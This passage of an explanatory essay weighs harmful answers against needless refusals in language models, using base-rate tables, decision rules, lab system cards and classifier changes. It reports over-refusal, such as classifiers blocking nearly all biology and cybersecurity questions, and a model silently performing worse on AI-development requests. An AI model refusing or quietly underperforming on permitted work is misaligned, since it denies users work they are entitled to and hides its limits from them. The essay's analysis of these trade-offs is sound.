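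$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

where $h$ is the size of the reward model's error on an answer. The second term depends only on the starting model, so it stays fixed during training while the first term grows.

Suppose the reward model is wrong by 3 points on 1% of the starting model's answers and exactly right on the rest, so its average error is 0.03. A policy that gives the misjudged answers 58% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 2 from the starting model, but it raises the average error to 1.74.

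The example also shows that a pilot sample can miss errors. A sample of 50 answers would have a 61% chance of containing no misjudged answers, in which case the estimated error would be zero. The inequality doesn't supply a value for $\alpha$ either, so Wang and colleagues tune it on validation prompts scored by the stronger model.

In practice, $\alpha$ may matter more than the pilot estimate. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, and their best version peaked at a KL divergence of about 32. If the budget uses the same KL measure as their results, drift had added about 325 to the budget by then. Their default fixed budget was 2.5 times the number of answers sampled per prompt, or only 20 for a group of eight.

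### Comparing several radii

After finding a plausible range of radii, the developer trains at several points within it. The results in this table are invented.

| Radius | Accuracy on expected preferences (%) | Accuracy under the feared shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
| 0.02 | 87.1 | 77.5 |
| 0.05 | 86.5 | 79.0 |
| 0.10 | 84.5 | 79.8 |
| 0.20 | 81.0 | 79.2 |

The developer can rule out the unhedged version and the version with a radius of 0.20 without deciding how much each measure matters. A radius of 0.02 does at least as well as no hedge on both measures, and a radius of 0.10 does better than 0.20 on both.

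To choose among the other three, a developer has to estimate how likely the shift is. Moving from 0.02 to 0.05 loses 0.6 points of accuracy if preferences stay as expected and gains 1.5 if they shift, so it raises expected accuracy only if the chance of the shift is above 29%. Moving from 0.05 to 0.10 loses 2.0 points or gains 0.8, so the chance must be above 71%.

Differences this small can be noise. With 2,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about 0.75 points. Testing every version on the same pairs reduces the noise in the comparison, and repeating each training run with several random seeds shows how much the results vary between runs. The developer should then measure the chosen version on fresh data, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

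### A base-rate example

For refusals, the drawbacks of each setting depend heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful and a developer can choose among three settings.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 0.2 | 200 | 1,998 |
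| Middle | 95 | 1 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 99 | 5 | 10 | 49,950 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one raises both refusal rates by 4 points. Because harmless requests are far more common, the model then refuses 40 more harmful requests and 39,960 more harmless ones. The move is worthwhile only if answering one harmful request is more than 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. For the move from lenient to middle, that threshold is only about 53 times.

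The share of all refused requests that are harmful is a poor guide to this decision. Under the strict setting, about 1 in 51 refused requests is harmful, but among the additional requests it refuses, only 1 in 1,000 is. This matches the refusal threshold from earlier, because a developer who considers answering a harmful request 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one would refuse any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

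The calculation also assumes that every refusal of a harmful request prevents the harm. If half of the people who were refused got the same help elsewhere, the ratio would have to double to 1,998.

### Three rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to pick the setting with the smallest weighted sum of losses. For example, the developer might decide that a harmful answer is 500 times as bad as a needless refusal. The next table shows the totals under this weighting for two possible numbers of harmful requests per million, in units of one needless refusal.

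| Setting | Loss with 1,000 harmful | Loss with 2,000 harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 101,998 | 201,996 | 142,096 |
| Middle | 34,990 | 59,980 | 80 |
| Strict | 54,950 | 59,900 | 19,960 |

If the developer expects 1,000 harmful requests, the weighted sum favors the middle setting. This rule makes its assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them. But few people can say confidently whether the ratio should be 500 or 5,000.

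Instead of naming a ratio, a developer can cap the number of harmful answers and make the model as helpful as possible within that limit. If the cap is 20 harmful answers per million requests, only the strict setting meets it. Caps suit harms that no amount of convenience could justify, and they are easy for an outsider to check. However, a cap still implies a ratio. Tightening it from 50 harmful answers to 10 means accepting 999 needless refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. Whether a model meets the cap also depends on its traffic. If harmful requests tripled to 3,000, the strict setting would exceed the limit of 20 without any change in the model.

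OpenAI describes safe completions as maximizing helpfulness within the limits of its safety policy. The training reward that Yuan and colleagues use is less strict. It multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 earns more than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.6. Severe or definite violations get a safety score of zero and so earn no reward, but for minor violations the reward trades safety against helpfulness much as a weighted sum does.

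Minimax regret is useful when the developer can't say which of several conditions will hold. It selects the setting whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the middle setting, which is best with 1,000 harmful requests and only 80 units worse than the strict one with 2,000. Minimizing the worst-case loss would instead favor the strict setting (59,900 versus 59,980), even though its loss is 19,960 units higher than the middle setting's with 1,000 harmful requests.

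But the regret rule depends just as much on the range of conditions. If there could be 3,000 harmful requests, the middle setting's largest regret would rise to 20,120 and the rule would select the strict setting. Adding a more extreme scenario can therefore change the decision even if no one thinks that scenario is likely.

For most subjects, a weighted sum is the best default, with a check that the choice holds under plausible changes to the cost ratio and the base rate. A cap makes more sense for catastrophic harms, where an estimate of the average loss would mean little.

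### Different settings for different subjects and users

The break-even ratio depends on the base rate, so no single setting suits every subject. This table shows the same change, from the middle setting to the strict one, for three kinds of traffic.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Extra harmful requests stopped, per million | Extra harmless requests refused, per million | Break-even cost ratio |
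|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2,000 | 38,000 | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 39,960 | 999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 40,000 | 99,999 |

The strict setting would be easy to justify for requests to write attack software but unreasonable for requests about cooking. Vetting users also affects which setting is justified. It lowers the share of harmful requests and makes refusals more damaging, because a professional who asks about a pathogen usually has a practical need for the answer.

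Anthropic applies both distinctions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two sets of safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

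Even within one subject, the details of a request can indicate who is asking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but its classifiers are meant to block the same search in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often don't. Stated intent also matters under OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior. Its models may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but should refuse even general information to someone who has said they plan to cause harm.

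A harmful answer can also do more damage when the model is more capable. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models had no special cyber safeguards until September 2026, when the company announced them for Sonnet 5.5 because it judged the new model's cybersecurity skills comparable to those of the larger Opus 5 (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026).

Vetting favors people backed by an institution over independent researchers and students. A vetted account is also a valuable target for theft, so the lower base rate holds only as long as the vetting works.

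### What laboratories say about the cost of refusing

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says that failing to help usually has drawbacks, even when it is the right choice. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response for the whole group. It says some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one person in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

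Refusing when the chance of harm is one in a thousand implies that a harmful answer is at least 999 times as bad as a needless refusal. At one in a million, the implied ratio is at least 999,999. The constitution gives these thresholds as illustrations and doesn't assign them to particular subjects.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to assume good intentions by default and to refuse only when a higher-ranking rule requires it. It also sets some absolute limits, such as on help with weapons of mass destruction. For requests that are neither clearly harmless nor absolutely prohibited, it gives no ratio for weighing the harm of complying against the harm of refusing.

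### What the system cards measure

The system card for Fable 5.1 gives two operating points, one without a system prompt and one with the prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The last column of the table combines these results with an assumed rate of 1 harmful request in 1,000.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, without → with prompt (%) | Over-refusal rate, without → with prompt (%) | Needless refusals per extra harmful answer avoided |
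|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 → 99.53 | 0 → 0.34 | 70 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 → 98.54 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 173 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 → 99.54 | 0.01 → 0.59 | 223 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 → 99.20 | 0.59 → 1.54 | 375 |

By these figures, adding the prompt to Fable 5.1 is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than 70 times as bad as a needless refusal. The real break-even ratio is probably lower, because all the harmless test requests touched on sensitive subjects, and models refuse ordinary requests less often. But Anthropic graded harmful requests conservatively. Much of Fable 5.1's shortfall without the prompt came from answers about illegal drugs. Many of these discouraged use but still included procedural detail, so the harmful answers the prompt prevented may have been fairly mild.

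A more serious limitation is that these tests ran without the classifiers that screen requests in the released product. Classifiers can account for most of what users lose. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its classifiers flagged went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the company had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

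That average combines very different rates for different subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two outside measurements. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Neither a 0.59% over-refusal rate nor a 5% trigger rate would have usefully described the product to a biologist.

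Falling back to a weaker model hurts the user less than a refusal does, and comparing Fable with Mythos can show how much. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but in Anthropic's own table Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working in a command line. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that the cyber safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The safeguards are a filter around the model rather than a fine-tuning method, but the comparison is cleaner than many in the research literature because nothing else about the model differs.

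A developer can also make a model more helpful and less safe at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without the production safeguards, the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often of the models tested, but refused malicious ones least often. This looks like a move along the frontier. Anthropic compensated in the released product with what it calls a temporarily wider safety margin, which it plans to narrow as its classifiers improve.

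### Checking again after release

Developers can learn from real traffic which of their assumptions were wrong. In August 2026, two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic changed the model's biology safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, retrained the classifier on new data, and checked that it still generally caught harmful content.

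If that check was right, most of the original blocks had stopped requests that Anthropic was willing to answer. This fits the base-rate example, in which 91% of refusals at the middle setting affect harmless requests. Some of the reduction may come from a more permissive policy rather than a more accurate classifier.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic also sampled real sessions from earlier models and had a language model identify the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Such samples are a better guide to over-refusal than benchmark prompts because they have the same mix of tasks as actual use.

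Harmful answers are much harder to find this way. At the middle setting, a random sample of 100,000 requests would yield only about five. Users complain about needless refusals, but people who get harmful help have no reason to report it, so a developer who adjusts the model only in response to complaints will tend to make it too lenient. The developer also needs to search specifically for misuse and have people regularly try to break the safeguards.

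Users can report a hedge only if they can see it. Fable 5 initially became less effective, without notifying the user, on requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. The software developer Simon Willison reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

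### What laboratories do not publish

The system cards give one or two operating points for each model. They don't include a frontier showing what other settings would have achieved, so a reader can't tell whether a model's over-refusal was unavoidable at its level of protection or came from poor training. They also don't give the assumed share of harmful requests or the weight placed on harmful answers relative to wrongful refusals. A phrase like "wider safety margin" shows the direction of a choice but not its size.

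The thresholds for stricter safeguards can also be unclear. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its second biology threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that the company hadn't made clear what result would have crossed it.

Developers have good reason to keep details such as a classifier's exact boundary private, because knowing it would help attackers stay just inside it. That reason doesn't apply to a cost ratio or a curve of refusal rates for each broad subject, because neither reveals how to disguise a request.

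### Who should set the costs

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves how much weight to give needless refusals and harmful answers. They have the best data on how people use their models, and they can change a setting within weeks. But their own losses don't match society's. A needless refusal mainly hurts the user, while a harmful answer may hurt someone who has never used the model. A developer may train its model to refuse too much if it fears bad publicity, or too little if it fears losing customers.

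Users know best what they lose when a model refuses, so there is a case for letting them adjust settings that affect only themselves. That case doesn't extend to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, because the possible victims have no say in the user's choice. For those harms, a public body has a better claim to set the limit, as the military did when it specified a stability margin for the X-29 and then openly relaxed it. A public limit could go out of date quickly as models improve, so it would need regular review.

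Outside experts, such as biologists, can estimate how much a particular answer would help someone make a weapon and how much research would be delayed by blocking it. Their expertise doesn't settle how many delayed experiments are acceptable to prevent one misuse, because that is a question of values. If a developer published the ratio it uses to weigh these harms in each subject, the people affected could at least dispute it.
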